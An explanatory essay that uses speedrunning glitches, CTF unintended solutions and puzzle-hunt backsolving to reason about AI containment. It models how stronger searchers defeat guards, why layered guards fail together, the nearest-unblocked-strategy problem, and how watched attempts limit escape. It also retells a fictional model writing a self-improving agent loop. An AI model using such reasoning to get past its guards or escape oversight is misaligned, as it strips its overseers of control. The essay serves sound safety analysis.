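# What Speedrunning, Capture-the-Flag Contests and Puzzle Hunts Show About Designers Facing Stronger Searchers

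## Designers, searchers and unplanned routes

Speedrunning is the practice of finishing a video game as fast as possible. A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a computer-security competition in which contestants solve challenges to reveal secret strings, called flags, which they exchange for points. In a puzzle hunt, teams race through a linked set of puzzles, often over a single weekend, as in the Mystery Hunt held each January at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In each of these activities, a designer builds an obstacle with a way through it in mind, and searchers then look for any way through. Searchers can be individuals, communities or programs. An unplanned route is a way to the goal that the designer did not foresee.

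Searchers in all three fields tend to write down what they find. Their records provide evidence about how well designers foresee unplanned routes and which design methods have survived a determined search.

Containment means technical limits on what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. People compare it with speedrunning, capture-the-flag contests and puzzle hunts because its designers also build barriers for the behaviour they expect, and the system may look for gaps more persistently than they did.

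### One case from each field

In January 2003 a player named Steven Banks showed how to collect two items in *Metroid Prime*, a Nintendo GameCube game, without first beating a rock monster called Thardus. The designers had placed Thardus as a guard, meaning a check or barrier that blocks a route. Players took the term "sequence break" from the discussion that followed. It means reaching a place or item without first completing the steps the designers meant to require.

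The 2018 qualifying round of the Code Blue CTF contest included a program that compared its input with the flag. In hxp's *Code Blue CTF Quals 2018*, a contestant describes ignoring most of the program and using its error message, which revealed enough about each wrong guess for a short script to recover the flag piece by piece. The contestant had also noticed a different defect, probably an intended one, but didn't need it. The challenge's author confirmed that this was an "unintended solution", the usual CTF name for an unplanned route to the flag.

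In a puzzle hunt, ordinary puzzles, called feeders, each yield a word or phrase, and a later puzzle, the metapuzzle or "meta", uses those answers. *Puzzle structure in 2015* (Plotkin, 2011) gives an invented example in which the answer to each of ten feeders is the ten-letter name of a scientist or inventor. Solvers list the names in the order of each person's famous discovery and read down the diagonal (the first letter of the first name, the second letter of the second, and so on) to find a ten-letter word. A team with nine of the names sees INS-GHTFUL and can finish the meta at once.

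The same team can then backsolve the feeder it is missing, which means deducing its answer from the metapuzzle without solving the feeder itself. The answer has to be a scientist whose name has ten letters, the fourth an I, and who made a discovery between the dates of the two neighbours on the list, say 1880 and 1915. After a little research, the team submits MARIE CURIE.

### How each field keeps score

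Speedrunners compete in categories, which are sets of rules that each game's players agree on. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ones. "Any%" allows players to reach the end by any means, and "100%" usually also requires them to complete most of the optional objectives. *Super Mario 64* has separate categories for finishing with 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 of its stars. Other categories forbid particular techniques, such as leaving the area where the player is supposed to stay.

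"Glitchless" is the hardest rule to state. A glitch is game behaviour, usually from a software defect, that the developers did not intend, but players disagree about what counts as one. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* examines the rules for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998). The game's speedrunners admit that they cannot define a glitch exactly, and they have settled their list of permitted and banned techniques by vote. Any% leaderboards are therefore a better record of unrestricted search than glitchless ones, which also depend on what a community decided to count as a glitch.

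A speedrunner is a searcher and also an optimizer, someone who keeps the best result so far and tries to improve on it. A stronger optimizer finds better results or needs fewer attempts. One way to become stronger is to make a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), preparing the inputs frame by frame and having software replay them. One TAS of *Super Mario World* achieves arbitrary code execution, which means using a program's ordinary inputs to make it run instructions of the user's choosing. Cook and colleagues stress that people work these runs out by hand, without AI search. They also observe that no human run can beat the best TAS, because the inputs of a faster run could be recorded as a new TAS. The best TAS is therefore a limit on human runs by definition, but this doesn't prove that no faster route exists.

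*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency that closely examined 22 notable events, gives a good general description of CTFs. Most contests use a format named after the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which players choose from independent challenges, each consisting of downloadable files, a remote server or both. A challenge's author typically builds something with a weakness and puts the flag where only someone who exploits the weakness should be able to read it. rCTF's *Challenge design*, part of the manual for a contest-hosting platform, recommends keeping a working solution script for every challenge and having two colleagues play it before release.

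Flags follow a standard format so that a computer can check them, and no judge reviews how a contestant found them. Some contests give each challenge a fixed value. Many others base the value on how many teams have solved the challenge by the end of the contest, using the number of solves as a proxy for difficulty. In those contests, an easy unintended solution lowers the scores even of teams that used the longer route, because more teams solve the challenge and its value falls. If the flag is a phrase or a joke, a contestant who has recovered half of it can sometimes guess the rest, much as Plotkin's team fills in the missing letter.

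The first team to solve the last puzzle wins the Mystery Hunt, so going back to fill in a missed feeder (backsolving) helps a team only if the rules reward it. In 2011 they did, because each solved puzzle brought a team closer to unlocking new ones. The organisers also added a checkbox to the answer page for teams to report that they had backsolved. Plotkin thought everyone backsolved a great deal more that year, and that it made the event more fun.

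### What "unintended" can mean

People use the word "unintended" for routes with different histories. Designers knew about some of these routes and left them alone. In *Wolfenstein II*, players can run straight past one of the bosses, as Öjerfors, who designed that part of the game, acknowledged in interview remarks carried by Game Developer. Öjerfors wanted people to play the fight. An early paper design gave the boss a big shield to block the way past, but it made the fight too slow and the team dropped it. The team tolerated this route, so it isn't evidence of poor foresight.

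An overlooked route is one that the rules allowed but no designer noticed. Harvey Smith, who led the designers of *Deus Ex* (2000), described how players could climb any wall in the game by attaching a proximity mine to it, standing on the mine, and attaching another one higher up. Everything worked as built, but the team had not connected the fact that mines were solid with the fact that solid objects can bear a player's weight. Video Games Chronicle's *‘I was amazed’* describes a recent parallel in the Zelda game *Echoes of Wisdom*, where players combine beds with a tornado enemy to fly over large sections, a trick that one of the developers said "we hadn't thought of".

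A defect is a point where the implementation departs from the rules as the designer understood them. In *Ocarina of Time*, a closed door is supposed to stop the player, but a well-timed sideways hop lets the character slip through one door and skip the first three dungeons. In *A Practiced Practice*, Scully-Blaker uses this example to distinguish implicit rules, which ordinary players assume, from explicit rules, which are whatever the code permits. Scully-Blaker thinks that runners, given enough time, often know the explicit rules better than the people who made the game.

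Only overlooked routes and defects are failures of foresight. A designer who overlooks a route has the rules right but misses a consequence, while a designer with a defect is mistaken about what the rules are, and no amount of thinking about the intended rules would reveal it. Ricksand adopts a similar distinction from a YouTube video by a speedrunning commentator, EZScape, in which a glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result and an exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. Ricksand also explains that the code cannot serve as the standard, because if the code is the rules, players cannot break them, and glitches, exploits and even cheat codes are all equally legitimate. The standard has to be what the designer took the rules to be.

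Some cases are hard to classify. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, by Burket, Chapman and colleagues, describes a challenge from PicoCTF 2014, a contest for school students, that asked teams to decrypt a message. The organisers' software made 100 versions, each with a key picked at random from 256 values. One version's key was zero, which leaves the text unchanged, so teams that received it could copy the flag out of the message. Right answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones on that version, while wrong answers outnumbered right ones by roughly ten to one on the others. This seems better described as a defect than as an overlooked route, even though zero was a legal key, because the challenge promised an encrypted message and this one was in plain text.

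Designers may also approve a route only after players find it. Remedy, the studio behind *Alan Wake 2*, learned from a speedrunner's video that players could press an elevator's buttons from outside it. According to 80 Level's *Remedy Won't Fix a Bug in Alan Wake 2 Used by Speedrunners*, the studio had missed this during development and immediately decided to leave it in. Remedy now welcomes the route, but it still failed to foresee it. Sorting cases this way requires the designer's testimony about what the team knew and when, which doesn't exist for many entries in a glitch catalogue.

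### When a design has held up

Here, a design "held up" if searchers with the motive and time to find an unplanned route found none, or found only harmless ones. An obscure game with no known glitches does not count as having held up, because nobody has tried to find any.

The allowance for harmless routes matters because some designers expect to miss routes and plan for it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, Spector, the game's director, recalled that the team put crates outside the boundaries of its maps so that players who got over the edge could climb back in. This made getting over the edge matter less, even though the team had not worked out every way to do it. Spector said the game proved sturdier than anyone had a right to expect, and that luck played a big part.

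Contest organisers do something similar with the servers that host their challenges. rCTF's *Common mistakes* advises them to treat every challenge as already compromised and to assume that participants can run their own code inside it, even if the intended solution doesn't require that. If organisers plan this way, contestants can get the flag by an unintended solution without compromising the underlying server.

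### Aims, attempts and repairs

Whether an unplanned route does harm depends on the designer's goal. Game developers mostly want people to enjoy themselves, so a skipped boss may not matter to them, and Öjerfors's executive producer prefers games that are easy to speedrun. A CTF author usually wants to teach something. Venax (2025), in *How You Can Write CTF Challenges*, names novelty, learning value and fun as the marks of a good challenge, and warns that a contestant may bypass a sophisticated ten-step solution with a ten-line script. Contestants are racing for points and will take any shortcut the rules permit, so Venax wants authors to look for unintended solutions while testing. Among puzzle-hunt designers, the 2011 organisers made room for backsolving, but the 2013 organisers wanted a hunt without it.

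The amount of searching differs greatly between speedrunning and CTFs. Cook and colleagues count more than 5.4 million runs and 2.4 million registered users on Speedrun.com, the main site for sharing runs. Even that understates the effort, since runners tend to upload their successes and not their failed attempts. Speedrunning also has no closing date, whereas a typical online CTF lasts 24 or 48 hours. PicoCTF 2014 was unusually generous, giving 3,185 eligible teams 12 days to solve 66 challenges, with no limit or penalty for wrong answers. Where players could use repeated attempts in place of the intended solution, rCTF advises organisers to limit the rate of connections or make each attempt take more effort.

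Puzzle hunts often limit guesses. Puzzles Wiki's *Solving Strategies* recommends backsolving most strongly where those limits are loose, because a team that guesses wrong too often may be locked out of the puzzle for a while. Holding up for one weekend under limited guessing is much weaker evidence that a puzzle is well designed than twenty years of speedrunning is for a game.

Repairs after release also make it harder to judge how much designers foresaw. Before consoles could download updates, designers could change only the copies they had not yet sold. Later discs of *Metroid Prime* blocked some of its better-known sequence breaks, as the questioner in the *Interview with LeRoy Strauss* pointed out, but the original discs still allowed them. Old games are therefore a fairly clean test of foresight, because players can still find whatever the designers missed. If developers patch a game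 regularly, a short list of working glitches may reflect only diligent repair.

CTF organisers can repair a challenge during the contest. One PicoCTF challenge rejected some correct flags because of a mistake in its answer-checking code, which the organisers quickly patched after it was discovered about 30 minutes into the contest. If a challenge has an unintended solution, organisers may release a corrected version as a separate "revenge" challenge. Comparing the two versions can reveal both the intended and unintended routes, so rCTF suggests locking the new source files with the old flag so that only teams that solved the original can compare them.

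A hunt's organisers have less room to make changes during the event. Changing a feeder's answer after release would break the metapuzzle that depends on it, so they can mostly adjust only the flow of hints, free answers and newly unlocked puzzles.

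## Why foresight falls short, and whether the argument extends to AI

Designers miss routes partly because many more people attack an obstacle after its release than before. Suppose each attempt independently finds a particular unplanned route with probability q. Then all N attempts miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is 0.00001, or one chance in 100,000, testers who make 1,000 attempts find the route about 1% of the time. Players who make a million attempts between them almost always find it. If the game has 50 such routes, the testers find half of one on average, and the players find nearly all 50. The testers have a 61% chance of finding none. They would need about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of finding any particular route.

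How much testing helps depends heavily on q:

| Chance per attempt (q) | Chance that 1,000 attempts find it | Chance that 1,000,000 attempts find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Testing therefore removes only the easy routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the result in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue about software security. Companies commonly fix every bug that troubles a significant fraction of users, then ship the product with holes that appear only when someone searches for them. Yudkowsky thinks this is often the right decision, because many products have little of value at stake.

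Real attempts are not independent. Members of a test team tend to try similar things, so 1,000 of their attempts count as fewer than 1,000 independent ones. Players' attempts count for more because players share discoveries and build on each other's results. But most players follow the intended route and aren't searching, so a million copies sold do not amount to a million attempts in the formula.

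### Stronger searchers and more searchers

Extra searchers raise the number of attempts, N, while a stronger searcher raises the chance that each attempt succeeds, q. If q rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes about 460 attempts instead of 460,000, so in that range one strong searcher can replace a thousand ordinary ones.

If q is zero for ordinary searchers, no number of them will succeed. The *Super Mario World* run that achieves arbitrary code execution is close to this case. Nobody who is trying to finish the level will enter the right inputs by luck, but someone who has studied the game's code can construct them.

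MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, has a numerical version. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. A random input then has a 10^−2,300 chance of being bad. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^27 inputs and almost certainly found no bad ones. But someone who understands the program may be able to write a bad input directly.

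Yudkowsky concludes from this that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects for unusual states, even without hostile intent, will reach states that chance never would. The example is also encouraging, because the searcher's intelligence makes no difference if a program has no bad inputs.

A searcher may also know things that the designer doesn't. *Cognitive uncontainability* (from Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the AI articles) gives the example of showing people of the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They might understand cooling a house with river water, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. A designer who lacks the searcher's knowledge could likewise see an unplanned route and not recognise that it works.

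This can't be true of every obstacle. The entry *strong uncontainability* on the forum LessWrong concedes that no intelligence can surprise anyone at tic-tac-toe, where people can list all the positions. It bases its argument on domains that are rich and partly unknown, such as human psychology, and on the historical claim that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th. A software sandbox is far smaller than the world of either century, and its designers built it themselves, so the comparison is very loose.

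### Layers of guards that fail together

Designers often respond by adding guards, hoping that if a searcher passes one, the next one will stop them. If an attempt has a 1% chance of passing each of three guards, and the guards fail independently, its chance of passing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 0.5% of attempts also hit a flaw that all three guards share, such as relying on the same list of authorised users. The total becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000001, or just over 0.5%, about 5,000 times the first figure. Adding a fourth guard with the same flaw leaves the total at 0.5%, whereas making the shared flaw half as common halves the total.

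Testing the guards one at a time gives little warning of the shared flaw. Each would let through about 1.5% of attempts instead of 1%, and a designer who multiplied the three rates together would estimate a risk of three in a million, when the true risk is 5,000 in a million. Over 1,000 attempts, three independent guards would let someone through about 0.1% of the time, while guards with the shared flaw would do so more than 99% of the time.

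The 0.5% could instead be the probability the designer assigns to a shared flaw existing. In that case retries don't raise the figure above 0.5%, but if the flaw exists, a searcher who has learned to use it gets through every time.

MIRI's dialogue illustrates the same dependence with keys. A philanthropist proposes encrypting a password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. A security expert asks whether seven keys in seven places would be even better. An attacker who has reached the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so they can probably read the other keys too. The code added to hide the extra keys might even contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

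### The security mindset

The expert's solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that it can compute from the password but can't feasibly reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole file still can't log in with what it contains.

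The term "security mindset" is associated with the security expert Bruce Schneier. LessWrong's entry *security mindset* quotes his description of professionals who can't enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. His example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought a better idea would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

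Yudkowsky divides the skill into two parts. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions, by treating the system's safety as an argument and removing premises from it. For example, a designer who hides the password file must assume that nobody can read the disk, and hashing the passwords removes that assumption. Yudkowsky still considers extra layers worthwhile as a fallback, but behind one simple defence that the designer expects to hold. The crates outside the map boundaries of *Deus Ex* are a similar fallback, because they are useful only if the designers were wrong about the boundaries.

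The dialogue applies this to AI by considering a system that might improve itself overnight. Yudkowsky advises that the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve the next step. This works however fast the system improves, so nobody has to guess the speed. More generally, operators should list what the system may do instead of what it may not, and nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, because a designer who counts on the search to fail is relying on their own foresight.

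A practical objection to thinking this way all the time is that it can lead people to see the strangest dangers everywhere. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a page for a university course, gives this warning. It starts from the premise that perfect security doesn't exist, so security is a matter of analysing risks. To keep the mindset rational, it suggests threat modelling, which means working out what needs protection, from whom and against what. Incentives are also a problem, because people remember the expert who predicted a failure and forget the many predicted failures that never happened. Glitch catalogues have a similar bias, since they seldom record the walls that players failed to get through.

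### Patches and their neighbours

A designer who learns of a bad route will usually block it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that the search will often then find a similar bad route. If option X scores highest in a search and the designer adds a penalty that excludes X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

In the article's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy, and each patch its programmers make works until the AI becomes capable enough to consider something new. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. Later it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It then considers cocaine and, after they have penalised every listed drug, inventing a new one. When they ban it from administering any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, and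 then to advertise heroin.

The argument works only if three conditions hold. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which a neighbour of X can succeed for the same reason X does. The domain must be rich enough that nobody can list all the neighbours. The designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because anyone can check that a program barred from the centre has no near-copy of that square to play instead. Chess fails the third, because its rules define a win exactly.

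When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often adopt one that only just complies with the new law. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, describes the same pattern in Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that devised fleets for a naval wargame. Several times, the game's rules changed and Eurisko found nearby strategies that still worked.

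Arbital again recommends approving a limited set of strategies instead of banning items from an unlimited one. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that an AI could instead learn from enough patches what the designers intended, and apply it to cases they never mentioned. The post leaves this question open, partly because the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

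Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied on the Arbital page that the argument is basically sensible but addresses a design that looks doomed anyway. He expected reasonable developers not to build a system to maximise an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. Yudkowsky answered that other designs would probably turn out to maximise something over a rich space too, once someone had worked out the details. They disagree about which systems people will build. The second condition matters most for containment, and it varies greatly. A guard around a program that can send only "yes" and "no" has far fewer neighbours than a guard around one with a web browser.

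### Predicting success without predicting moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains why designers might have grounds to expect a route even if they cannot foresee what it will be. An amateur who watches Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster can't predict Kasparov's next move, and would make the same guess for either player in the same position. Yet the amateur can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is taking them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn, but can confidently predict that they will arrive there.

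Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this point more precise with an imaginary opponent. Suppose you assign a probability to each move that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for any one turn are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed and your prospects get worse, whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

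Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that simple systems can also have predictable outcomes and unpredictable steps. A pinball follows an unpredictable path but still ends up in the hole, and a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. Another reader replied that anyone who knows the odds at each bumper can work out where the pinball will end up without attributing a goal to it. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough, because one also has to know that he is trying to win. The thermostat is a better comparison, and it makes the claim less mysterious without refuting it.

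So a designer who can't think of a way past a guard has weak evidence that none exists. But predicting that the stronger player will win requires a record of success in the relevant domain, which Kasparov had, and assumes that a win is available. Kasparov can't win from a position with no winning line if his opponent makes no mistakes. As Arbital acknowledges, the reasoning also fails in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Whether a contained AI has a way to win depends on the guards.

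### What computability theory rules out

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof rules out one universal check that a designer might hope to use to find unplanned routes in programs.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended the result to harm. Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Since Turing proved that this is impossible, the checker cannot exist.

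Rice's theorem is more general and covers every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do.

These proofs concern a single method that must give the right answer about every possible program. Particular programs can still be checked, and *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some inputs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that adds two numbers and prints the sum will stop. A checker may also return "don't know", and a cautious designer can refuse to run any program it doesn't clear. This blocks some harmless programs, so it doesn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires the control strategy to let through everything that gives no reason to predict harm.

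Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such partial methods would help with a superintelligence. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has some property, works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious problem for proving things about the AI itself, but a less serious one for proving things about the guard, which can be a much smaller program. Engineers have produced proofs of that kind for real software.

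Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and recommend building systems from parts with already proven properties. One of their constructions starts with a neural network that always finishes after a fixed number of steps. A second program, the judge, checks each output. If it rejects one, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept, so every output satisfies the judge. But someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want, and the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies again there. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone puts the network in a loop to make an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the loop to stop after a set number of steps.

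A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can enter. Melo and colleagues reply that a machine with only a megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and that checking any computer takes a much bigger one, which would itself need checking. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, grants that one can verify a fixed, finite system in principle, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. The paper then proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system certified as safe will remain safe after modifying itself. This is a good reason not to let a contained system rewrite itself unchecked, but a designer can still freeze the system or examine each new version before running it.

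The theorems explain why no one can build a universal detector of unplanned routes. They do not give the value of q for any actual guard. A particular guard may have no unplanned routes, even though no general method could have shown this.

### Speedrunning as a way to build intuition

Jay Bailey suggested in a short forum comment that the more convoluted speedrunning glitches are a good way to build intuition for what strong optimization looks like, even when the optimizers are people, or groups of people who achieve what no individual could. One of Bailey's examples is a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64* that exploits quirks of the code to reduce the number of A button presses. The other is a glitch that players make more reliable by paying attention to the hardware outside the game.

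Bailey hoped that such videos would reach sceptics who take AI seriously but confuse "bug-free" with "secure". A bug-free program behaves properly in normal use, while a secure one also does so when someone deliberately pushes it into the narrow states where bugs might appear. *Super Mario 64* is bug-free in this sense for most players, but record-setters exploit bugs in the same game.

A reply in the same discussion questioned how far the comparison applies to AI. It argued that speedrunners have studied the game's code and memory from the outside, a view that a program inside the game would not have. Another participant answered that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, are well known for finding exploits from inside a game without any model of its code. Both points seem right, but they concern different abilities. A system can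 find a glitch by chance over many rewarded attempts, or it can work one out from knowledge of how software works. A contained AI that has learned from large amounts of text about operating systems may already have much of the outside view.

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a LessWrong post, proposes building a tool that watches a game's memory and recognises glitchy behaviour in any game, which would ruin the game for speedrunners. Like speedrunners, systems trained by reinforcement learning exploit glitches in their environments, until people patch them by hand. If the tool worked in general, it would probably also work for AI training, at least below superhuman levels.

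People would score the tool on each game. It would gain 10 points, multiplied by the glitch's importance, for blocking a glitch, and lose 5, multiplied by the benefit to the player, for blocking play that was clever but fair. There would also be a penalty for needing many hours of glitch-free play as examples. If the tool slowed a game down, its score would be multiplied by the proportion of frames dropped, so a tool with a positive score would do better by dropping more of them. The author obviously meant to penalize dropped frames, so the rule is an accidental example of the problem this report describes.

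The author, who had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier, gave an 80% chance that it was worth doing at all, a 25% chance that someone could build a general tool, and a 50% chance that the methods would transfer well to AI training. If the last figure assumes that the tool exists, the chance of both is about one in eight.

One commenter thought that a tool that worked for all games was close to impossible. The author suggested finding where each game stores the player's position and watching for sudden jumps, but granted that someone could easily design a game to defeat this method. Another commenter argued that the tool would be unnecessary if human feedback could teach a system the fuzzy boundary between clever play and glitches, because developers could use that feedback to train the AI directly. If feedback couldn't teach this boundary, the tool wouldn't work either. The author conceded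 that this might be right but defended the tool as one of several low-effort measures.

That defence has the layered-guard problem. If the detector and the AI both learn what a glitch is from the same human judgments, they are likely to have the same blind spots, so the detector will help least where the AI most needs correcting. Speedrunners, who know glitches best, haven't managed to define one either; those who play *Ocarina of Time* settle their list by vote.

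### Whether a trained system has to be an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2023 response to Yudkowsky that computer security is the wrong model for AI. In security, attackers adapt to defences, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. But if a training technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope observed that the clever attacks that got ChatGPT to break its rules came from users, not from the model trying to jailbreak itself. Pope agreed that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argued that the sensible aim is to avoid creating one, and that the possibility of one doesn't make today's training adversarial.

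Other critics add that neural networks are much less brittle than ordinary software. One flipped bit can crash a program, but a network usually still works after losing some randomly chosen weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. However, random damage is the easy case in MIRI's kilobyte example, and networks that tolerate it can still fail on inputs chosen to fool them.

Pope's argument is persuasive about training but less so about containment, which has to hold even in the 1% of cases where training went wrong. If training usually succeeds, containment is less likely to be tested, but it isn't any stronger.

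A related objection is that speedrunners *want* to break the game. They enjoy glitches and win status by finding them, while an AI with an ordinary task has no such wish. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on LessWrong, replies with a story about a language model that has no goals, memory or plans. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that repeatedly queries the model for ideas and runs code to carry out each one. The user declines to run it. In the essay's account, running it might have led to a crash, a pile of unwanted orders, or a growing network of programs that improve themselves. The model wrote the program because it had learned to give effective answers, not because it wanted any of these outcomes.

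Because the story is fiction, it shows that the sequence is conceivable but not how often it would happen. Its general point is still sound, since a search for results can find an unplanned route even when the searcher has no interest in breaking things, as Eurisko's did. Motive does affect the amount of searching. A speedrunner keeps looking after finding a good way to the end, while an AI that can finish its task by the intended route may never examine the guards. Speedrunning records therefore probably overstate how hard such an AI would look for ways past its guards. They are a closer match for an AI that can't reach its goal without getting past a guard, and experiments are needed to find out how AI agents behave in that position.

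### Free retries and watched attempts

A speedrunner can fail 10,000 times and try again without penalty. A contained AI may get few attempts, and people or programs may be watching. The difference is large. In the search model, with q = 0.00001, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is only 0.01%.

Suppose instead that the system can keep trying until someone catches it, and that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being caught. The chance that it succeeds before being caught is q / (q + 0.01(1 − q)). For q = 0.00001, this is about 0.1%, compared with near-certainty for the million unwatched players. For q = 0.1, it is about 92%. Watching therefore protects well against a weak searcher that needs many attempts, but much less against a strong one that needs only a few.

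The limit on attempts may also be looser than it appears. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns practice on a copy of the game, saving and reloading until a trick works. An AI system that could study or simulate a close copy of its safeguards would likewise make most of its failed attempts before its first observable one. An AI company may also run thousands of copies of a system at once, and the designer has to count all their attempts. If the copies can't share what they learn, each has to start from scratch, but one success may still be enough to do harm.

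Old console games are also easier to exploit for other reasons. They lack modern software's protections against abnormal inputs, and their players have had decades to build tools and take notes. Their designers also stopped working on the games once they were released, whereas the operators of a contained system can respond to a failed attempt by repairing the guard or shutting the system down, provided they notice the attempt and recognise it as one.

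## What catalogues of game glitches show

Players of many popular games keep public lists of the glitches they have found. These lists record mistakes that got past the developers, so they are a good place to look for the kinds of mistake that designers miss most often. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) classifies 237 glitches from four Nintendo games in which a character called Mario runs and jumps past obstacles. *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) and *Super Mario World* (1990) are two-dimensional, and *Super Mario 64* (1996) is three-dimensional.

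### Sorting 237 glitches by cause

The researchers took their glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan encyclopedia whose entries usually link to a video. They themselves reproduced all but three of the glitches in the earlier games. The glitches in *Super Mario 64* were too difficult for them to perform, so they relied on other people's demonstrations.

They looked for the programming weakness that would best explain each glitch. They started from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses run by the non-profit organisation MITRE, and added a new category whenever nothing in it fitted. They ended up with 32 categories, 25 from the CWE and seven new.

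The researchers classified the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* as "incorrect behavior order". Mario is supposed to jump only when he is standing on something, but a player who runs him into a wall at the right height can make him jump again from the side of it. The game moves Mario first, then corrects his position if he has ended up inside a wall. Before the game finishes correcting it, the jump code checks for a solid block under his feet and finds one of the wall's bricks.

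They then sorted the categories into the groups of an existing scheme, the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight groups despite its name. Two groups, security features and encapsulation, contained no glitches.

| Group | *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) | *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) | *Super Mario World* (1990) | *Super Mario 64* (1996) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
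| Error handling | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Badly drawn boundaries | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Misuse of a programming interface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time-and-state errors happen when a game does things in the wrong order or records its current state incorrectly. Error-handling glitches begin with a situation the programmers didn't plan for. Input-validation errors come from using a value without checking it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, a player who has 128 lives and loses one gets a "game over", because the game can't store a number that large correctly. The paper's text puts the share of input-validation errors at a third, but its table gives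 18%. A badly drawn boundary lets players reach places that should be closed. In *Super Mario 64*, for example, they can get onto the castle roof with a precise jump from a boundary wall.

The seven new categories contain 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total, so a standard list of known weaknesses covers the other three quarters. Designers with such a list might not have avoided those glitches, because programmers can know that software often fails to clean up after an interruption and still miss the particular interruption that causes trouble in their own game.

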